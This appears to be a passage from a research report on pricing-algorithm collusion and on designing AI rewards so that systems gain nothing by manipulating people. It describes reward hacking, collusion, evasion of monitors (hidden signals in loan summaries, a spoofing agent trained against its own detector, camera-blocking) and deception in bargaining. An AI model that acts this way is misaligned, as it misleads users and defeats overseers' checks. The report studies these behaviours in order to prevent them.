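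In the United States, using the same vendor isn't enough by itself to prove an agreement. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The claim did not depend on the software pooling the hotels' confidential data.

According to Machine Herald (2026), California's AB 325 took effect on January 1, 2026. It amends the state's main antitrust law to cover pricing algorithms that competitors share. It bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and coercing others to adopt the algorithm's prices. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents among landlords since December 2025. Both laws mainly address shared tools, so two shops with separate programs could still keep prices high without breaking either law.

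EU and British law prohibit agreements between competitors and also "concerted practices", which are looser forms of coordination that still require some contact between them. Firms are allowed to adapt on their own to what rivals do. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines hold firms responsible for what their algorithms do, but they don't make it illegal for a firm to set high prices independently. Clark and Ershov quote a 2019 British expert panel that thought the law might have to change if more evidence emerged of algorithms coordinating by themselves.

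Even a very broad definition of agreement would not cover the effect Brown and MacKay describe. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) stresses that a single firm with a superior algorithm can start this kind of harm.

### Proposed remedies

Authorities could audit algorithms before or after firms use them. Clark and Ershov suggest running a program through simulated markets and flagging it if it responds to price cuts in a way that keeps prices high. This is hard because, as the simulations with Q-learners show, a response that looks like punishment may not deter a clever rival, and because matching a price cut is also normal in a competitive market. Clark and Ershov also recommend a more modest first step, a census of the software that petrol stations use.

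Some evidence supports limiting what algorithms can observe. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, agents with no memory of past prices kept prices close to the competitive level. But *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) summarizes research in which agents with imperfect information about their rivals still colluded, though somewhat less. Evidence from real markets gives stronger support to restricting private data. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* reports that large retailers in Melbourne used a private data-sharing platform to coordinate, and that margins rose by about 30%. Hiding public prices is harder, because drivers and competitors look at the same websites.

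Regulators might also try to separate algorithms that have adapted to each other, for example by requiring competitors to use different vendors. The simulations only partly support this, since re-matched Q-learners partly recovered their high prices and Lee's mixed markets did not reliably have lower prices. Lee also cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which telling language models not to collude failed, while outside enforcement reduced collusion. No evidence from real markets yet shows that separating algorithms would help.

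A platform such as Amazon can change the rules its sellers compete under. In simulations, directing more buyers to cheaper sellers can lower prices, though simple versions of this policy may fail when the sellers' algorithms put a lot of weight on future profit. Amazon already tends to give its main "Buy Box" to a cheap offer. But according to The Sling, a website on competition policy, companies that sell repricing tools advertise that they avoid price wars and try to raise prices once a client has won the box.

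Sivachandran and Paleja propose changing the learning algorithm itself. Their method, CURB, compares the prices an agent chooses after its rival has cooperated with those it chooses after its rival has undercut it. The agent's reward becomes

profit − λ × ½ Σ |P(price after undercutting) − P(price after cooperation)|

The sum runs over all prices, and λ sets the size of the penalty, which is zero for an agent that ignores what its rival did. Suppose an agent charges a high price 90% of the time after cooperation and 20% of the time after undercutting, and otherwise charges a low price. The difference is 0.7, so at λ = 0.1 the agent loses 0.07 in each period.

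Sivachandran and Paleja prove that a large enough penalty prevents stable collusion that depends on threats of punishment. The penalty alone doesn't guarantee competitive prices, so CURB also nudges the agents towards them during training. In simulations, the combination greatly reduced collusion among Q-learners, and the method also worked with agents that used neural networks.

The proof assumes that punishment keeps prices high, but the audit of 1,024 simulated pairs gives reason to doubt this. A firm would also have little reason to install a penalty that lowers its own profits unless a regulator required it. A strong penalty on retaliation could also discourage some ordinary competition, because an honest competitor often cuts its price when a rival does.

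## Whether narrow systems can do without models of people

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building useful systems without models of people, because such systems should have difficulty manipulating them. The researchers mostly had in mind future AI far more capable than a petrol-pricing program. Their proposal also depends on whether a very capable system with a limited job would keep to that job.

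### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that it would. The worry is that almost any goal gives a sufficiently intelligent system a reason to gather resources, improve itself and avoid being switched off. Drexler recalls the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that a system could pursue even the best possible game of chess by turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery.

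Drexler replies that this reasoning applies only to goals of indefinite scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and acquiring more computers next year would not help it translate that sentence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. If so, a superintelligent system can also have a goal of limited scope and duration.

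Training can reinforce this limit. If developers penalize a system for the time and computing power it uses, off-task planning adds to the penalty without increasing the reward, so optimization tends to remove it. Drexler compares this to the tradeoff in vehicle design between a race car's speed and a bus's passenger capacity. Many narrow AI services together could do everything we might want from a general AI, including developing new services.

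The objective "make as much money as possible" isn't bounded in this sense, though it sounds narrow. Drexler imagines a learning system that has internet access and is rewarded for money paid into certain accounts. It might bet against a company's shares and then manipulate the news or crash a power grid. Byrd's simulated trading agents also had a profit objective, but they could take only a few kinds of action.

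Drexler limits a system's task without limiting its knowledge. A good translator needs to know about human motives and cultural references. Driving software trained only on road traffic might be unprepared for a child chasing a ball, which is rare on roads but common in playgrounds. Drexler even wants developers to train models of human approval on news, fiction, law and other records of how people judge each other's actions. Other systems could use these models to reject plans that people would object to.

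### Services that advise or please people

A bounded service can still have an incentive to manipulate its user. Suppose an advisory system recommends a plan worth 10 to a client, who gets nothing by declining. If the client accepts an honest description half the time, the expected result is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If hiding the risks raises acceptance to 90%, the expected result is 9, so a system scored on results learns to hide them.

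Drexler proposes scoring the advice only on what would happen if the client followed it. Both descriptions then score 10, so hiding the risks gains nothing. This works for advice because the client's decision can be left out of the score, but it doesn't work for a sales agent or a political persuader, whose job is to get the other person to accept.

Even for advice, Drexler expects competition to favor manipulation. If developers succeed by attracting users, the most appealing advice will prevail, much as false news stories can attract attention. One of his examples is the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training objectives included forming emotionally supportive relationships and making conversations as long as possible. Drexler expects enormous scope for AI systems to "please the people they harm", and suspects that some of the resulting policy questions can't be resolved.

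The argument for bounded services is about whether systems acquire wider aims, not whether the services are harmless to their users.

### The case against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that researchers also try to build advanced systems that know as little as possible about people. In their transit example, developers test an AI system on invented cities before letting it design a real network. Its designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. How much the developers should trust these designs depends on whether the system models people.

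The reviewers can only approve what looks good to them. A system that understands transport but not reviewers will get approval mainly by producing good designs. If it also understands reviewers, it can get approval by producing designs that appeal to them. Suppose half of all designs are good, and reviewers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of approved designs are good. If the system's knowledge of reviewers raises the approval rate for bad designs to 60%, only 60% of approved designs are good.

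Kumar and Garrabrant call this a loss of *independent audits* and compare it to studying past exam papers instead of the subject. Leaving out human models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Developers who keep repairing a system until its designs pass are also selecting for designs that fool them. This selection is weaker, because developers repair a system far less often than the system evaluates its own options.

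Another argument is that a system that models people well is close in design to one that manipulates them. The 2017 negotiation agents, for example, used the same network to predict people's replies and to choose the message likely to get them the best deal. The agents sometimes feigned interest, although nobody had added a component for deception.

Programming errors may also do more harm in a system that models people. Kumar and Garrabrant give the toy example of a reversed sign, which makes a system minimize what it should maximize. The error does much less harm if that quantity is puzzles solved than if it is something people care about. Someone might also try to control a system built to protect human values by threatening what people value. More speculatively, a very detailed simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

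### What a system loses without them

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their case as decisive, and they list four difficulties:

- It is unclear how to put such a system to good use. One that is superb at proving theorems has no information about which results would improve anyone's life.
- Information about people gets in anyway. A transit problem involves passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever designed it.
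- People leave out things they care about when they write down a goal, and a system that doesn't understand people can't easily fill the gaps.
- Copying aspects of human thinking may be the best way to do some jobs, and those aspects may be hard to separate from human preferences.

Excluding models of people also has a safety drawback, because people can't closely oversee a system without giving it information about themselves. Supervisors who correct a system's reasoning as well as its results can stop a bad plan before anyone acts on it, but their corrections show the system what they notice and what they accept. Developers who wanted to keep such information out would have to give up much of this oversight, and might end up with a system that has little information about people but whose reasoning nobody has checked.

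A physics system could get most of its information about people from feedback on its reasoning, but a sales system already needs a lot of that information, so the feedback adds little. For most of the tasks in this report, then, avoiding that small addition wouldn't justify giving up oversight.

One practical advantage of banning models of people is that inspectors may find it easier to tell whether a system is modeling people at all than whether its modeling is manipulative. This helps with a system that designs engines, but not with one that negotiates, because negotiation is expected to involve some modeling of people.

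### Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a stricter form of the idea. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user and models minds only in ways its developers have approved. It could still understand materials and technology extremely well, but it should be much less able to deceive its programmers. The restriction might also make self-improvement harder, and it would keep the AI from modeling hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe.

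One way to keep a narrow system from modeling people is to use a filter that reliably detects every attempt to do so, including attempts to model things that people only partly affect, such as market prices and passenger numbers. Blocking models of these things would make the transit designer useless, but allowing them would also allow a pricing agent. Another way is to have people approve each new topic before the system models it. Arbital warns that this would take a lot of vigilance, especially if the system requested a new topic every second.

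In a reply on Arbital, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, says he would find it shocking if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubts that the restriction would make the problem much easier. He argues that if a system is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This argument seems less convincing for narrow products. A persuasive chatbot that misleads its users may be doing what it was trained to do, and its knowledge of people is a large part of what makes it effective.

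The name refers to behaviorist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner, who avoided explaining behavior by mental states. Skinner taught animals elaborate routines by rewarding the right actions, without a detailed model of what they were thinking. A machine could influence people in the same way, which is a weakness in the proposal.

### Applying the advice to Diplomacy, spoofing and prices

Some narrow tasks can't be done well without predicting people. In no-press Diplomacy, DORA, an agent trained without human games, scored about half as much in games with people as agents whose training was anchored to human play. Persuasion systems are scored by how much they change someone's belief. A company could build one without a model that predicts people, by trying messages at random and keeping the ones that worked, but the system would still be learning how to influence people.

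The Overcooked agents are a partial exception, because several learned to cooperate with strangers without human data. But they still had to learn how different partners behave, so a system trained without human data may still have a model of how people act.

Other systems learned harmful strategies without an explicit model of people. Byrd's spoofing agent and the Q-learning sellers learned only which actions were profitable, so they had no knowledge of people that anyone could have deleted to make them safe. They harmed only simulated traders and buyers, but the same kind of learning would reinforce actions that exploit real people.

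Byrd's agents weren't easy to audit even though they had no models of people, because the guided versions had been trained against the same detector that was used to evaluate them. An audit isn't independent if the system was trained to pass it, whether the auditor is a person or a program.

These simple agents had no skill they could use elsewhere. The spoofing agent's table would not help it write a fraudulent email or talk an engineer out of switching it off. The Q-learners' high prices mostly disappeared as soon as the learners met an unfamiliar partner. By contrast, the language models that Wei and colleagues trained as prosecutors also made things up in unrelated conversations. Avoiding models of people can therefore limit how far harmful behavior spreads to other tasks, but it can't make a system behave well within its own task.

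### Products built on language models

The proposal assumes that developers can choose what a system knows. Drexler argues that they can, since information missing from a system's inputs will be missing from its outputs, and nobody who knew physics but no language could infer a Wikipedia article. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly expected an AI trained in a computer-generated world to be much less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video.

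Many narrow products are now built on language models trained on human text. The shop-running agents and the GPT-4 sellers were general models instructed to do one job. Such models have learned from many examples of people arguing, bargaining, apologizing and lying. Withholding a customer's profile removes little of this knowledge, and personal data made little difference in the largest persuasion study.

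This change weakens Drexler's argument less, because the argument never required systems to be ignorant. But it relied partly on training that removes off-task abilities, whereas developers train language models to have as many abilities as possible. When a company gives a model a short instruction to sell shoes, the model keeps its other abilities. The limits then have to come from outside the model, such as restrictions on which tools it can use, whom it can contact and how long it runs.

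Developers can still leave language models out of jobs that don't need them. A pricing program that can only output a number may learn to keep prices high, but it can't talk its rivals into a price floor the way one of the shop-running agents did. Developers can also separate the parts of a larger system, so that a transit-planning program works from maps and passenger counts, and a language model with no say in the design explains the result to the public. Reviewers would then need to judge the plan itself, because the language model could still write the explanation to please them.

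Companies could also put more effort into building AI for physics and engineering than for sales and marketing. A sales agent still needs knowledge of customers, but the company building it can choose what to reward it for.

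## Removing the incentive to influence people

If designers choose a system's reward carefully, the system can know a great deal about people and still gain nothing by changing them. Several proposed remedies alter the reward in this way and leave the system's knowledge alone. In small simulations, they reduce how much a recommender changes its users. They help much less with a system whose job is to persuade or bargain.

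### Drawing the incentive

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) used these diagrams to work out which variables a system would gain by influencing. A diagram for a recommender could have three boxes labeled "posts shown", "the user's later opinions" and "clicks". The posts are the system's decision and the clicks are its reward. One arrow runs directly from posts to clicks, because people can click only on what they see. Another runs from posts to opinions, and a third from opinions to clicks.

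The system has a *control incentive* over the user's opinions if it can gain reward by changing them. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that, whatever the numbers in the model, a control incentive requires an unbroken path of arrows from the decision, through the opinions, to the reward. The recommender has such a path, but it may still have no incentive, because the opinions might not affect how often people click. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

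The looser 2019 definition counted any variable that would be worth controlling. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) points out that this overstates a system's incentives, because it includes things the system can't affect. For example, the opinions a user held before seeing any posts influence clicks, but no arrow leads from the system's decision to those opinions.

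Designers can remove a recommender's incentive to change users' opinions by keeping those changes from affecting its reward. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes. The designers might train that model on posts offered one at a time. If it learned from people who had already scrolled through a feed, its predictions would include the effects of the earlier posts.

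The 2019 paper also describes a method, proposed by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, for systems that answer questions. Suppose investors ask whether a company will fail within a week, and the system earns reward for being right. A prediction of bankruptcy might frighten investors and so come true. Armstrong proposes tossing a biased coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets zero reward. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it was right. The system therefore never earns reward from its effect on readers. Nobody could train a persuasion system this way, because people have to read a message to be persuaded by it.

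### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) offers a more general method. It calls a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs are one example. A share price may be another, since moving it on purpose can be illegal market manipulation.

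A *path-specific objective* scores each action as if the delicate state had kept its natural value, meaning the value it would have had under some default behavior. The action's other effects still count.

A hypothetical recommender serves one user for two days. A calm item gets 0.5 clicks each day. An outrage item gets only 0.4 clicks on the first day, but it changes the user so that the second day yields 0.9.

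| Item shown today | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary reward | Reward with tomorrow's preference held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Outrage | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Outrage scores higher than calm under ordinary reward. The path-specific objective assumes that tomorrow's user will have the preference they would have had anyway, which is worth 0.5 clicks. Outrage then scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is less than calm scores. The system may still predict that outrage would change the user, but that prediction no longer raises outrage's score. The safe-shift penalty for recommenders uses a similar idea.

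The objective doesn't reward the agent for keeping the delicate state constant. In one small test, an agent can reach an ice cream by a long path or a short one. The long path earns a reward of 1 because the ice cream melts, and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent scores its plans as though the person were still standing there, so it takes the long path. If it makes random moves 10% of the time, it sometimes knocks the person in by accident and then takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful in many cases, although one might hope for an agent that helped the person out.

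Someone has to define how users' preferences would "naturally" develop. The most principled option is to simulate how users would change under a trusted default policy. It is simpler to assume a rule for how preferences drift, or to freeze them at their current value. In a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, all three options slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts. They reduced accuracy only slightly and added less than 15% to the training time.

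This remedy would be harder to apply to real users. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure the score, because it combines the effects of showing someone the outrage item with the preferences they would have had without seeing it. A company would have to rely on simulation or further assumptions. In practice that probably means modeling how people's tastes change, so a company that followed the advice to avoid human models would struggle to use this remedy.

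### Short horizons and hidden incentives

A much simpler remedy is to count only today's clicks by setting γ to 0. Calm then scores 0.5 and outrage 0.4, and there is no need to predict what the user will be like tomorrow.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that this can fail even if the reward stays the same. The opportunity to gain by changing users still exists but is hidden from a learner that never gets credit for later benefits, and another part of the training process may reveal it. The researchers built two tests simple enough to show clearly when this happens.

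In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. However, guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other easier to predict next time. A learner that guesses high gives up accuracy now to make its future task easier.

The other test is a repeated game in which the learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
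|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting raises the reward by half a point in the current round but lowers it by a full point in the next. A learner that counts only the current round should therefore always defect, earning −0.5 per round, even though always cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but it represents any action that gives up reward now for more later, such as trying to change a user's tastes.

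Plain short-sighted learners almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts their settings. With large populations, the learners often began to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for later reward. Each one still updated itself on immediate reward alone, but those that happened to cooperate scored better, so the outer loop was more likely to copy them. Companies that keep whichever feed does best in testing run a similar loop.

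Even without an outer loop, Q-learning with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. A learner that rarely switches actions mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, or defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. It can therefore overestimate the value of cooperation without taking future rewards into account. This resembles the correlated errors that may keep prices high in simulated markets.

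The team's proposed fix, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner cooperates, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so cooperators no longer outscore their rivals. In most cases, swapping cut cooperation to nearly the level of the plain learners. With only ten learners and selection after every step, cooperation still reached 20% in some tests.

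Context swapping did not work well in the news simulation, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt later borrowed. In that simulation, seeing an article makes a user more interested in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. Population-based training produced accurate recommenders sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Better recommendations can't fully explain this, because among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed users more at the same accuracy. When Farquhar and colleagues added context swapping, it slowed learning, so users' interests changed less at first. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests shifted more.

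A short horizon can also encourage bad influence. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gains clicks now but loses users' trust later. A recommender needs a longer horizon to account for that loss, and this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring them. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

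### Approval instead of results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines a short horizon with an overseer who looks further ahead. The overseer, a person or a program, judges how useful each action is likely to be later. The agent receives that judgment as reward, plus any immediate reward, but gets no credit for what actually happens afterwards. It can still learn to plan, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

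In one of their tests, a language model could learn to influence a later decision. It had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the application using only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions. Both versions received the same reward at each step, but MONA didn't credit the rewriting step for the success of the decision that followed.

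The protection disappears if approval depends on results. The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on the decision a frozen model produced from the summary.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn what to approve. The agent's job was to push one box into a hole, but it could cheat by blocking a camera and scoring twice. In the data released with MONA, ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time, and MONA never led to it. Heath's best learned overseer also prevented cheating, but the agent did its job only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal overseer. Heath's agents trained for at most 3,072 steps, while the original agents trained for about a million, so Heath's had little chance to learn either the job or the cheat.

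Farquhar and colleagues are also clear that MONA can't stop an agent from fooling its overseer within a single step, for instance by flattering them. This matters a lot for persuasion, because the reward model in the largest persuasion study picked one reply at a time for its predicted effect on the listener, and a shorter horizon wouldn't remove that incentive.

### Side effects and the choice of what to protect

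The two-day recommender chose calm only because outrage was less popular on the first day. If outrage got 0.6 clicks on the first day, its path-specific score would be 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the recommender would choose it. A recommender that counted only first-day clicks would choose it too. The user would change just as much as before, as a side effect.

Farquhar and colleagues call a state *stable* if unintended effects are unlikely to do it much harm, and they say their method provides safety only when the delicate state is stable. The interests of their simulated news readers were not stable, since even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Nobody has a general way to prove that a state is stable. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be stable because they already withstand influence from many directions, but this guess would need testing.

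The choice of which states to treat as delicate can also backfire. Suppose a clickbait item gets 0.7 clicks today but damages the user's trust, so it gets only 0.2 tomorrow. If the designers count changes in trust, clickbait scores 0.9, less than the calm item's 1.0. If they treat trust as delicate, the score leaves out the damage and counts tomorrow as 0.5, so clickbait scores 1.2 and is chosen. In the news simulation, the designers protected users' interests but let the system build loyalty, which they thought a service may fairly earn. Interests and loyalty are harder to separate in real users, since someone may keep coming back because the feed has changed their interests.

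### Which version of a person to serve

Another drawback of holding preferences fixed is that people may have good reasons to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that follows his original wishes will push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes.

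Judging outcomes by a person's wishes at each moment can create the opposite problem. In another of their examples, a user named Bob hates conspiracy theories. He rates the first one at −100, but it converts him, and he rates every later one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system scored on the sum of Bob's ratings does best by converting him.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, including short horizons and one similar to the path-specific objective. They found that each either allows influence the person may not want or is too cautious to be practical. One of their proposals allows only behavior that every version of the person would consider at least as good as the system doing nothing. In Bob's case, the two versions of him disagree, so the system has to do nothing.

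Some later work tries to sort good changes from bad instead of ruling out every disputed change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those that come from careful thought, from changes a system might ignore. It argues that designers need to understand why preferences changed to tell the two apart. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) objects that measuring people's satisfaction with a system can't show whether the system respected their wishes or shaped them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites Kanwal and Tran, who go further and treat alignment as regulating how AI affects the development of human preferences.

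These objections seem right, but acting on them means giving up the main attraction of path-specific objectives, which is that designers don't have to decide which preferences people ought to have.

### When influence is the task

In a persuasion task, the message affects the reward only through the listener's beliefs. If designers remove that effect, the system has nothing left to learn. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) demonstrated this with two tiny games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*.

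In one game, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise. It chooses to defend or retreat, and an attacker sees the choice but not the defender's strength. The defender earns 2 points if the attacker holds off, plus 1 for the action that suits its strength. A weak defender earns 1 point if it retreats, because the attacker then attacks, and 2 if it bluffs by defending, so an ordinary agent learned to bluff. When the researchers removed the path through the attacker's decision, the agent's choice affected only the point for the suitable action, and the weak defender learned to retreat.

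In the other game, an agent knows a number that another player has to guess, and its reward depends entirely on the guess. The agent normally gains when the guess is right, but 10% of the time it would gain more from a particular wrong guess. With the path cut, the agent learned nothing, not even to report the number honestly.

The researchers also tried *shielding*, which leaves the path in place but checks each new policy for deception and rejects any that fails. Shielding produced honest play in both games. But the check covered every possible situation, which is practical only in very small games, and it needed a safe policy to start from. A larger system would probably need to rely on a partial check, which an agent might learn to evade, as may have happened with Byrd's spoofing detector.

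Anyone who wants to forbid manipulation as well as deception also has to choose a definition of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues focus on bypassed reasoning, while *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) emphasizes hidden objectives that the user hasn't agreed to. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influence without someone's full awareness or understanding. The choice would matter for a sales chatbot that openly says it works for the seller and then invents a deadline to rush the customer. The false deadline interferes with the customer's judgment even though the chatbot's objective isn't hidden.

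In bargaining, designers could try to remove only the incentive to misstate facts. They could score the agent on the price it would have got if the other side had known the truth about any facts it misstated. The shop-running agent that invented a $1.00 soda quote would then have gained nothing from the lie, but could still have earned reward by asking for a discount. However, someone would have to notice that the quote was false and then estimate what the supplier would have charged without it.
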